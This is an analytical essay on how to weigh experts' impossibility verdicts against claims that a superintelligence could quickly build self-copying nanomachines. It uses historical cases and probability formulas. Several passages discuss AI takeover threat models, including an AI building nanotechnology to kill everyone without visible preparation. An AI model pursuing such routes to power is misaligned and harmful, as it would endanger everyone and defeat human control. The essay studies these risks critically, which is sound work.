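The best-known verdict that has held is the one against perpetual motion. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would stop examining proposals for such machines. Physicists did not establish the conservation of energy until the 1840s, so the Academy relied on mechanics and a long record of failures. Inventors have submitted new designs ever since, and none has worked.

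The Academy also refused to examine solutions to three ancient geometry problems. One was squaring the circle, which means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compasses. By 1882 mathematicians had proved that all three are impossible. All four verdicts held because the reasons for them applied to every design or construction, including those nobody had thought of.

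Sceptics have also been right about claimed discoveries. In the 1960s Soviet chemists reported that water that had condensed in very narrow quartz tubes was thick and boiled at a much higher temperature than ordinary water. Americans named it polywater, and one scientist warned in *Nature* in 1969 that it might spread through the world's natural water, a fear much like the later one about grey goo. The chemist Joel Hildebrand objected that water and quartz-like minerals had been in contact for millions of years, so if the minerals could turn water into a more stable form, no ordinary water should be left.

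Other researchers found that the samples were contaminated. One of them, Denis Rousseau, showed that his own sweat absorbed infrared light in nearly the same way as the samples. Boris Deryagin, who led the Soviet group, withdrew the claim in 1973. Hildebrand, a distinguished scientist who was 88 when he published his objection, was right.

In March 1989 the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced that they had produced nuclear fusion by passing a current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. When deuterium nuclei fuse in the known ways, about half the reactions release a neutron, so one watt of heat should come with roughly 850 billion neutrons a second, enough to endanger everyone in the room. Pons and Fleischmann claimed watts of heat but reported millions of times fewer neutrons than that. Most laboratories that repeated the experiment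 found nothing unusual. In 2019 a team funded by Google reported that it had found no evidence of the effect after several years of work.

The sceptics of 1989 were right about the announced cold fusion experiment, but anyone who said that nothing could cause fusion without great heat would have been wrong. Muons, which are short-lived particles like heavy electrons, can pull hydrogen nuclei close enough to fuse at low temperatures. Physicists first observed this in 1956.

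Polywater and cold fusion are only partly comparable with nanotechnology. Their critics were judging reported results, which other laboratories could check by repeating the experiments. A chemist who rejects every possible nanomachine is making a much wider claim and has no experiment to repeat.

### Famous mistakes and forgotten successes

Mistaken verdicts like Newcomb's are easy to find because a public event, in his case an aircraft flight, eventually proved them wrong. When an expert correctly says that something won't work, there is usually no such event, and people forget both the proposal and the verdict.

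If people remember wrong verdicts of impossibility more often than right ones, experts can seem much less reliable than they were. Suppose, for illustration, that experts give 1,000 such verdicts and 50 are wrong. If people remember 80 percent of the wrong verdicts and 2 percent of the right ones, they remember 40 wrong verdicts and 19 right ones. About two-thirds of the remembered verdicts are wrong, although the experts erred only 5 percent of the time. A list of embarrassing quotations therefore doesn't show how often experts are wrong.

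An essay by Yudkowsky argued that important technologies often still seem decades away to scientists five years before they arrive. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an online discussion of the essay, one commenter complained that it supported this claim with a couple of anecdotes and didn't discuss how typical they were. Another commenter answered that AI had been "ten years away" for longer than they had been alive.

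The record is also biased in the other direction, because a verdict counts as upheld until somebody overturns it. Some verdicts that seem to have held have never faced a serious test, and a few may have lasted because they discouraged the people who would have proved them wrong.

To measure the error rate, researchers would have to collect verdicts without knowing how they turned out, for example from every review in a journal over some period, and then follow each one for decades. No well-known study has done this. Clarke's "very probably wrong" generalizes from cases he picked because the experts were wrong.

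Age does not explain Clarke's cases well either. He joked that in physics "elderly" means over thirty. Bickerton was 84, but Richard Woolley was 29 when he called space flight "essentially impracticable" in a 1936 review for *Nature*. The author he was reviewing had reminded readers that people once thought aircraft impossible, and Woolley answered that the analogy might mislead. He was wrong about rockets, but his objection to the analogy was fair.

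Isaac Asimov, a science fiction writer and trained biochemist, later added a corollary to Clarke's law. He proposed that if the public rallies with great emotion around an idea that distinguished but elderly scientists reject, the scientists are probably right. Asimov's rule is as untested as Clarke's, but scientists do reject many ideas that never succeed.

### The optimists' record

Enthusiasts have forecast badly too. In the late 1990s, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that Drexler's kind of nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. The Nanofactory Collaboration missed its later timetable. Homi Bhabha, who led India's nuclear programme, predicted in 1955 that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades. Clarke's 1962 timetable put fusion power at about 1990 and the colonization of other planets at about 2000.

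Clarke could also be too cautious. In a novel he wrote in 1947, he guessed that people would land on the Moon in 1978, nine years later than they did. He says in Arsov's extracts that he generally overestimated how long it would take to achieve space travel and underestimated its cost.

Failed forecasts are memorable too, so this list gives no error rate either. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) provides some better evidence on optimists. It scored all one hundred innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, writing in 1967, considered very likely by the end of the century. A panel judged that fewer than half had arrived on time, although about 80 percent of the forecasts about computing and communications were correct. One list by two authors is a small sample, but Albright did not choose the forecasts for their outcomes.

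Yudkowsky's old forecast for nanotechnology was partly a judgment of how hard the engineering is, and it was far too optimistic. The missed date does not show that nanotechnology is impossible. He was also young when he made the forecast, and he has since disowned much of his writing from that period. But the one-week timeline in the bootstrap scenario depends on the same kind of judgment. He now relies on a much better designer to overcome the difficulty, and nobody has tested what a superintelligence could do.

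### What the failed verdicts had in common

Bickerton assumed that the fuel had to escape with the payload, Campbell assumed a particular flight path and acceleration, and Newcomb assumed that large aircraft would be copies of small ones. None of them showed that a designer had to accept his assumption. Kelvin was wrong about the inside of the Earth, which no designer could choose, but he too treated one possibility as the only one. The verdict that perpetual motion is impossible does not depend on treating one possibility as the only one.

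In several of these cases, someone could have found the weak point without knowing the outcome. Tsiolkovsky and Goddard had explained rockets before Bickerton wrote, and Perry had identified Kelvin's error. Samuel Langley, an American astronomer, had flown a steam-powered model more than half a mile in 1896, years before Newcomb's essay. Smalley's objection about fingers resembles the verdicts that failed, because it assumed a feature Drexler had not proposed.

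The rocket enthusiasts had a stronger case than the defenders of diamondoid nanotechnology have now, though. Air & Space Magazine's *H.M.S. Moon Rocket* describes how Clarke and other members of the British Interplanetary Society designed a lunar mission in the 1930s. They started from existing fuels and an equation for calculating the rocket's weight. Nobody has a comparable plan for a diamondoid replicator.

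A verdict that depends on an assumed design can also turn out to be right. Between 1946 and 1961 the United States spent about a billion dollars trying to build a nuclear-powered aircraft, while critics said the shielding and the risk of a crash made it impractical. No law of physics forbids such an aircraft, and a cleverer designer might have managed it, but nobody has flown one on nuclear power. Nobody can test Clarke's claim that people will achieve anything theoretically possible if they want it badly enough, because anyone can explain a failure by saying that people did not want it enough.

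These cases help identify mistakes a critic might be making, but they do not show how common those mistakes are. Clarke did not choose his cases at random. Even if someone had drawn five design-specific verdicts at random and all five had failed, the true failure rate could still be as low as 55 percent, since at that rate five failures in a row would happen about one time in twenty.

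## How to weigh an expert's verdict against an argument from capability

The record of experts' past mistakes gives no error rate that a reader could apply to a new verdict, so the reader has to judge each verdict by the reasons given for it. A useful first step is to replace words such as "can't" with a probability. In one online discussion, a researcher who works with the cell's molecular motors said that an AI could not deduce how to build nanorobots from existing data. Another participant called this overconfident, yet put the chance that an AI could do it below 10 percent. The same person compared taking that chance seriously to wearing a seat belt, which makes sense even though few trips end in a crash. The two barely disagreed about the science, but they did disagree about whether to treat a small chance as zero.

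### Three probabilities

Each of the three meanings of "impossible" corresponds to a probability: that physics permits the machine, that the designer finds a working design, and that someone can build it with the means and time available. The chance of success is

P(success) = P(permitted) × P(found, if permitted) × P(built in time, if found)

Each estimate should assume that its "if" condition is true. If a critic still half doubts that physics permits the machine when estimating the chance of building it, they count the same doubt twice, and the product of the probabilities is too low.

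Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that physics permits the machine. If it does, human designers have a 10 percent chance of finding a design, and then a 2 percent chance of building it in time. Their overall chance of success is 0.1 percent. If a superintelligence raises the chance of finding a design to 90 percent and the chance of building it in time to 10 percent, the overall chance becomes 4.5 percent, which is 45 times higher. With the same 10 percent chance of building it in time, a designer certain to find any design that exists would still reach only 5 percent.

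Physicists and chemists are the right people to ask whether physics permits the machine. A superintelligence cannot change the laws of physics, so the product of the probabilities cannot exceed P(permitted). P(permitted) depends heavily on the task. By titotal's estimates, it is 10 percent or less for self-copying diamondoid factories, even with unlimited time, but above 95 percent if any material will do. In the latter case, the dispute is almost entirely about finding the design and building it.

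Greater intelligence can help most with finding a design. The relevant experts on that step are computational chemists, protein designers and people who measure what AI systems can do, and they disagree widely. One commenter on titotal's post imagined 10,000 of the smartest human scientists and engineers with perfect memories and a billion years to think, but with limited computing and no useful experiments. The commenter guessed that this group would have about a 40 percent chance of working out how to build molecular nanotechnology. Another commenter, who runs a company in the field, said the group certainly could not do it by thought alone, just as a billion years of thought would not tell them how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back.

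The comparison fits facts such as the condition of a particular surface, but not the many facts that follow from known equations. A designer can also work around some kinds of ignorance by building a device for each possibility. Eleven devices cover every number of fingers from zero to ten, so the designer doesn't need to know the number. But if a machine depends on 20 facts with eleven possible values each, covering every combination takes 11^20 devices, or about 7 × 10^20.

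Experimenters such as Moriarty and the staff of commercial laboratories are the people to ask whether anyone can build the machine in time. Neither a Nobel Prize in chemistry nor expertise in AI helps much in judging how many rounds of tests an AI would need. A superintelligence could reduce the waiting by choosing better experiments, but it could not eliminate it.

Few people have tried to estimate these last two figures carefully. Denain and Ho argue that researchers have thought a lot about how good AIs might become, but not about how hard particular technologies are to develop. They could think of only one public study that works out an engineering route with explicit assumptions about AI. In that study, Damon Binder designs a simple solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and finds that the system could double in size within weeks. A similar study of molecular nanotechnology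 would be more useful than another general argument about intelligence.

### When the expert's argument may be flawed

An expert can give a precise figure and still have made a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this. They were writing about the risk that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth, but the method applies to any very low estimate. When an expert calculates the chance of an event X, the result is really the chance of X if the expert's argument is sound. With A meaning that the argument is sound, the full probability is

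P(X) = P(X|A)·P(A) + P(X|not A)·P(not A)

If the expert calls X completely impossible, P(X|A) is zero, but P(X) can still be well above zero.

Suppose a chemist says there is a one in a million chance that a superintelligence will build a diamondoid replicator within a few years. Suppose also that the chemist's argument has a 5 percent chance of containing a flaw, and that X has a 10 percent chance of happening if it does. Then

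P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 ≈ 0.005

The answer is about 0.5 percent, or 5,000 times the chemist's own figure. If the chemist had said one in a trillion, or zero, the answer would still be about 0.5 percent.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports a more extreme figure from the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who spoke of probabilities below 10^-40 in remarks at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Even if his argument had only a one in a billion chance of being flawed, and the flaw had only a one in a billion chance of leading to disaster, the probability of disaster would be 10^-18, which is 10^22 times larger than 10^-40. Nobody's reasoning is reliable enough to justify a figure like 10^-40.

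Ord and colleagues judge how likely an argument is to be flawed by dividing it into its theory, its model of the particular case and its calculations. The argument is sound only if all three are good enough. Retractions give a rough minimum for the rate of serious flaws. In one study of biomedical papers, journals had retracted about six in 100,000, but the researchers estimated a rate between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Minor errors are much more common. A sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in about 11 percent of their statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying.

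The weakest part of an expert's verdict on nanotechnology is usually the model, meaning the assumptions about what the machine is like. The quantum theory behind chemistry is very secure, and other people can check the calculations. But an incomplete model can mislead even careful specialists who know the theory. Before the American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954, specialists predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. They got 15 because their model left out reactions of one form of lithium in the bomb.

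If the theory behind an objection is 99.9 percent likely to be adequate, the model 70 percent and the calculations 98 percent, the argument has about a 69 percent chance of being sound and a 31 percent chance of having a flaw. A chance of a flaw as low as 5 percent is reasonable for a carefully checked general objection, but too low for an objection to a specific design, like Smalley's about fingers.

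### How likely the machine is if the expert is wrong

In the worked example, the 10 percent chance of X given a flaw affects the answer far more than the chemist's one in a million. Raising that chance to 50 percent would make the answer 2.5 percent, and lowering it to 0.1 percent would make the answer about 0.005 percent. Ord and colleagues call that chance the most difficult part of the formula to estimate, and they say that setting it very low requires a substantial argument. The 10 percent used here requires a substantial argument too.

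A flaw in an argument for safety, or for impossibility, does not by itself make the opposite conclusion likely. Ord and colleagues give an example. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American accelerator, had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in its safety case. The case relied partly on the fact that the Earth has survived so far, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year.

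Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* criticizes a similar habit in debates about the value of preventing human extinction. When a claim about an enormous future is challenged, its supporters assign it a modest-looking probability without much new argument, then rely on the size of the stakes to make their case. One of the blog's examples starts from a 0.01 percent chance that an estimate of 10^52 happy people is right. People can assign nanotechnology a round 10 percent chance in the same way.

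The figure is better estimated by asking what would still stand in the way if the expert's objection failed. Suppose that physics would then be 50 percent likely to permit the machine, and that a superintelligence would have a 50 percent chance of finding a design and a 40 percent chance of building the machine within a few years. The product is 10 percent. With only a week, the chance of building it might be 1 percent. Meeting that timetable would be very unlikely even if the chemist were wrong about the chemistry, and the answer to the worked example would fall from 0.5 percent to about 0.013 percent.

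Ord and colleagues argue that this method doesn't make everything dangerous, even though no argument is certain to be sound. They use the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can completely rule out that this will destroy the world, but nobody knows a mechanism by which it could, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, and the two risks cancel out. Drexler's calculations describe at least part of a mechanism for nanotechnology, so his machines deserve a higher probability than bhauth's friendly unicorn.

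The same formula lowers very confident claims about capability. Suppose a defender is 99 percent sure that a superintelligence would build the machine, but there is a 30 percent chance that the defender's argument is flawed, in which case the machine has only a 5 percent chance of being built. The overall probability is about 71 percent. Allowing for mistakes pulls extreme estimates on both sides toward the middle and affects moderate ones much less.

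### Many routes and shared obstacles

Defenders often say that a superintelligence would have many routes to its goal, so critics gain little by blocking one. If there are ten independent routes, each with a 10 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65 percent

But the routes may not be independent. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that a single obstacle blocks all ten, and that otherwise each has a 50 percent chance of working. Each route still has a 10 percent chance overall, because half of 20 percent is 10 percent. But the chance that at least one works is now

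0.2 × (1 − 0.5^10) ≈ 20 percent

Adding routes helps very little if one obstacle could stop them all. With a hundred routes instead of ten, the chance that at least one works rises to more than 99.99 percent if the routes are independent, but stays at 20 percent if they may share an obstacle.

Ten routes to a diamondoid replicator would probably share several obstacles, since they would all need stable parts, clean raw materials, a way to make the first stiff tools, and data about reactions that hardly anyone has measured. Routes to power in general have much less in common, so "there are many routes" is a stronger argument for Yudkowsky and Soares's wider case than for the bootstrap scenario.

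Critics should be just as careful when they count objections. Two independent objections that each have a 5 percent chance of a flaw will both be flawed only 0.25 percent of the time. Ord and colleagues cite a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider, the European particle accelerator, as a good example of layered arguments. The study argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate. If they did not evaporate, they would also keep their electric charge, which a dangerous black hole would have to lose. If they did lose it, such black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. bhauth's claim that his objections are redundant would be as strong if they were independent. But if two of them assume that the machine must filter its raw materials out of seawater or blood, and that assumption has a 3 percent chance of being wrong,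 both will fail at least 3 percent of the time.

### The sinking ship

Commenters on titotal's post disagreed about whether refuting one proposed route to an outcome should lower belief in the outcome. One commenter told a story about Alice, who keeps saying that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. Bob, an expert in steel and thermodynamics, explains why the boilers are fine. Alice replies that the ship will still sink because it will hit a sandbar. The commenter agreed that Alice could be right, but thought her listeners should become at least somewhat less confident in her.

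Another commenter replied that the story leaves out the saboteur, and rewrote a passage of *AGI Ruin*, replacing the AI with MacGyver, the television hero who improvises gadgets from whatever is at hand. People expect the ship to sink because MacGyver is on board and wants to sink it, and the boilers are only one example of how he might do it. Bob's report would therefore not measurably change this commenter's belief that the ship will sink.

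The first commenter answered that belief should surely fall if the ten clearest ways of sinking the ship all failed, so it should fall by a smaller amount when one of them fails. The second commenter replied with another chess example. If somebody predicts ten winning moves for MacGyver, tries them and loses, few people would think less of MacGyver's chess. The second commenter also said that "measurable" was meant literally. An estimate of 56.4 percent would still be 56.4 percent after Bob's report, and the other side had not said how far it should drop.

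If the ten routes are independent, refuting one lowers the chance that at least one works only from 65 to 61 percent. If they may share an obstacle, one failure is evidence that the obstacle exists. The probability of the obstacle rises from 80 to 89 percent, and the chance that at least one route works falls from 20 to 11 percent. After three failures, that chance is still 52 percent if the routes are independent, but only 3 percent if they may share an obstacle. Bob's reasons therefore matter as much as his conclusion. If the boilers are safe because of their thick walls, the sandbar is as dangerous as before, but if they are safe because the crew has locked MacGyver in a cabin, the sandbar is safer too.

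The chess reply works because strong players have a record of winning, and designers of replicators have no such record. Yudkowsky's argument also relies more on the nanotechnology scenario than the second commenter's story relies on MacGyver's boilers. He called the scenario a lower bound and said it was enough to make his point. If critics refute it, his argument loses that support, although it may have others.

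How far belief should fall also depends on the outcome in question. Another participant argued that nanotechnology is essential to one story, in which an AI kills everyone without any warning or visible preparation, because the AI would otherwise have to build and maintain supply chains that people could see. Refuting the bootstrap scenario should greatly lower belief in that story, but lower belief in an AI takeover of any kind by much less.

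### Can anything refute "it would find a way"?

A defender who can always name another route may seem to hold a belief that no evidence could change. The LessWrong page *the unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence* records the complaint that whenever critics rule out one route to superintelligence or extinction, "a new one will pop up".

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) develop the charge against Yudkowsky and Soares further. They have a stake in the matter, since they work in AI and begin by saying that critics expect their work to destroy the world. They write mainly about what AIs will want rather than what AIs could build. They argue that a theory of AI is unfalsifiable in practice if it makes predictions about future superintelligences but none about earlier systems. They point out that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office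 might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence. Similarly, a superintelligence might have a design for a replicator that nobody has thought of, but that possibility alone is no reason to expect one.

A commenter on the same LessWrong page replies that this is not how falsifiability works, and that evidence can change the probability even of an unfalsifiable claim. The commenter is right about probability. Failed designs can never strictly disprove that some design works, but each failure can make a working design less probable, as the ten routes show.

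One defender of the argument from capability told titotal's readers what could count as evidence against a superintelligence's abilities. The defender accepted physical arguments that cover large parts of the design space, such as a proof that the necessary bonds take more energy to form than so small a device could store. They thought an argument that the task needs impossibly long calculations might also work, but would be hard to make. They did not expect anyone to know in advance which achievable tasks a superintelligence would fail at. So physical arguments could refute the claim that "it would find a way", but the claim is much harder to refute by arguing that the AI would miss a design that physics permits.

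The claim is easier to test when it includes a deadline. If better thinking can replace most experiments, then stronger AI systems should need fewer rounds of testing for each working device, even in fields with little data. Laboratories can measure this now. For example, an AI could predict the results of ten untried mechanosynthetic operations, and researchers with suitable microscopes could then perform them. Suppose the AI has a 60 percent chance of getting at least eight right if the defenders' view of experiments is correct, and a 15 percent chance if the sceptics' view is correct. Someone who began at 50 percent should then give the defenders' view 80 percent after a success and 32 percent after a failure. The head of the nanotechnology company wrote, without giving figures, that fast simulations of such reactions had already made precise predictions that did not work as expected in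 the laboratory.

A failure by today's AI would be only weak evidence about a much better one. But if AI systems kept improving for years and the number of rounds stayed the same, the one-week timetable would become much harder to defend.

Defenders can also protect a claim by widening it. Yudkowsky has said he now mostly speaks of "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" makes people worry that nobody knows how to build diamond lattices mechanically. This is honest, and the wider term covers more materials, so at least one such machine is more likely to be physically possible. But *Nanosystems* is mainly about diamond-like parts, so its calculations give less support to machines made of other materials. A defender who widens the claim should estimate all three probabilities again.

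### When failing to find a design is evidence

Experts often reject a machine because they have looked for a workable design and not found one. How much this shows depends on how likely they were to find a design if there was one. If the chance that a design exists was *p* before the search, and an expert would have found an existing design with probability *q*, the chance after an unsuccessful search is

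*p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*)

If the chance that a design exists starts at 50 percent, a failed search lowers it to 9 percent when the search would have found nine in ten existing designs, but only to 47 percent when it would have found one in ten. When bhauth claims that he would be well placed to see a solution, he is in effect claiming that his own *q* is high.

An expert's chance of noticing a workable design may be high for simple designs and low for complicated ones. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that a simple replicator design works, a 25 percent chance that only a complicated one does, and a 50 percent chance that none does. An expert would notice a workable design 80 percent of the time if it is simple and 5 percent of the time if it is complicated. After an unsuccessful search, the chance that a simple design works is about 6 percent, and the chance that only a complicated one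 does is about 30 percent. The chance that any design works has fallen from 50 to 37 percent, and most of that is for complicated designs, which would take the longest to build and test. The expert's failure is therefore stronger evidence that a replicator can't be built in a week than that one can never be built.

For diamondoid machines, *q*, the chance that experts would have found a workable design if one existed, is probably low. Few people have searched, hardly any of them could test their ideas, and most had similar training and used the same approximate methods. If ten experts each have an independent 10 percent chance of finding a design, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will, but if they all look in the same places, they may do little better than one expert alone. An unsuccessful search by a superintelligence would be much stronger evidence that no design exists, which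 is one reason why human failure is weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could find.

### Questions to ask

For an expert's verdict of impossibility:

- Does the expert mean that physics forbids the machine, that nobody can find a design, or that nobody can build it in the time allowed?
- Does the objection apply to every design, or does it assume a feature that a designer could leave out?
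- Would the same argument rule out a living cell or anything else that already exists?
- How likely is the argument to contain a flaw, and what would still stand in the way if it did?
- If the expert has simply not found a design, how thorough was the search?

For an appeal to a superintelligence's ability:

- What exactly would it build, with what equipment and by when?
- What is the evidence that physics permits this machine, and not just a simpler one?
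- Which steps would better thinking shorten, and which consist of waiting?
- Could one obstacle block all the proposed routes?
- What result from an existing AI or laboratory would make the defender less confident?
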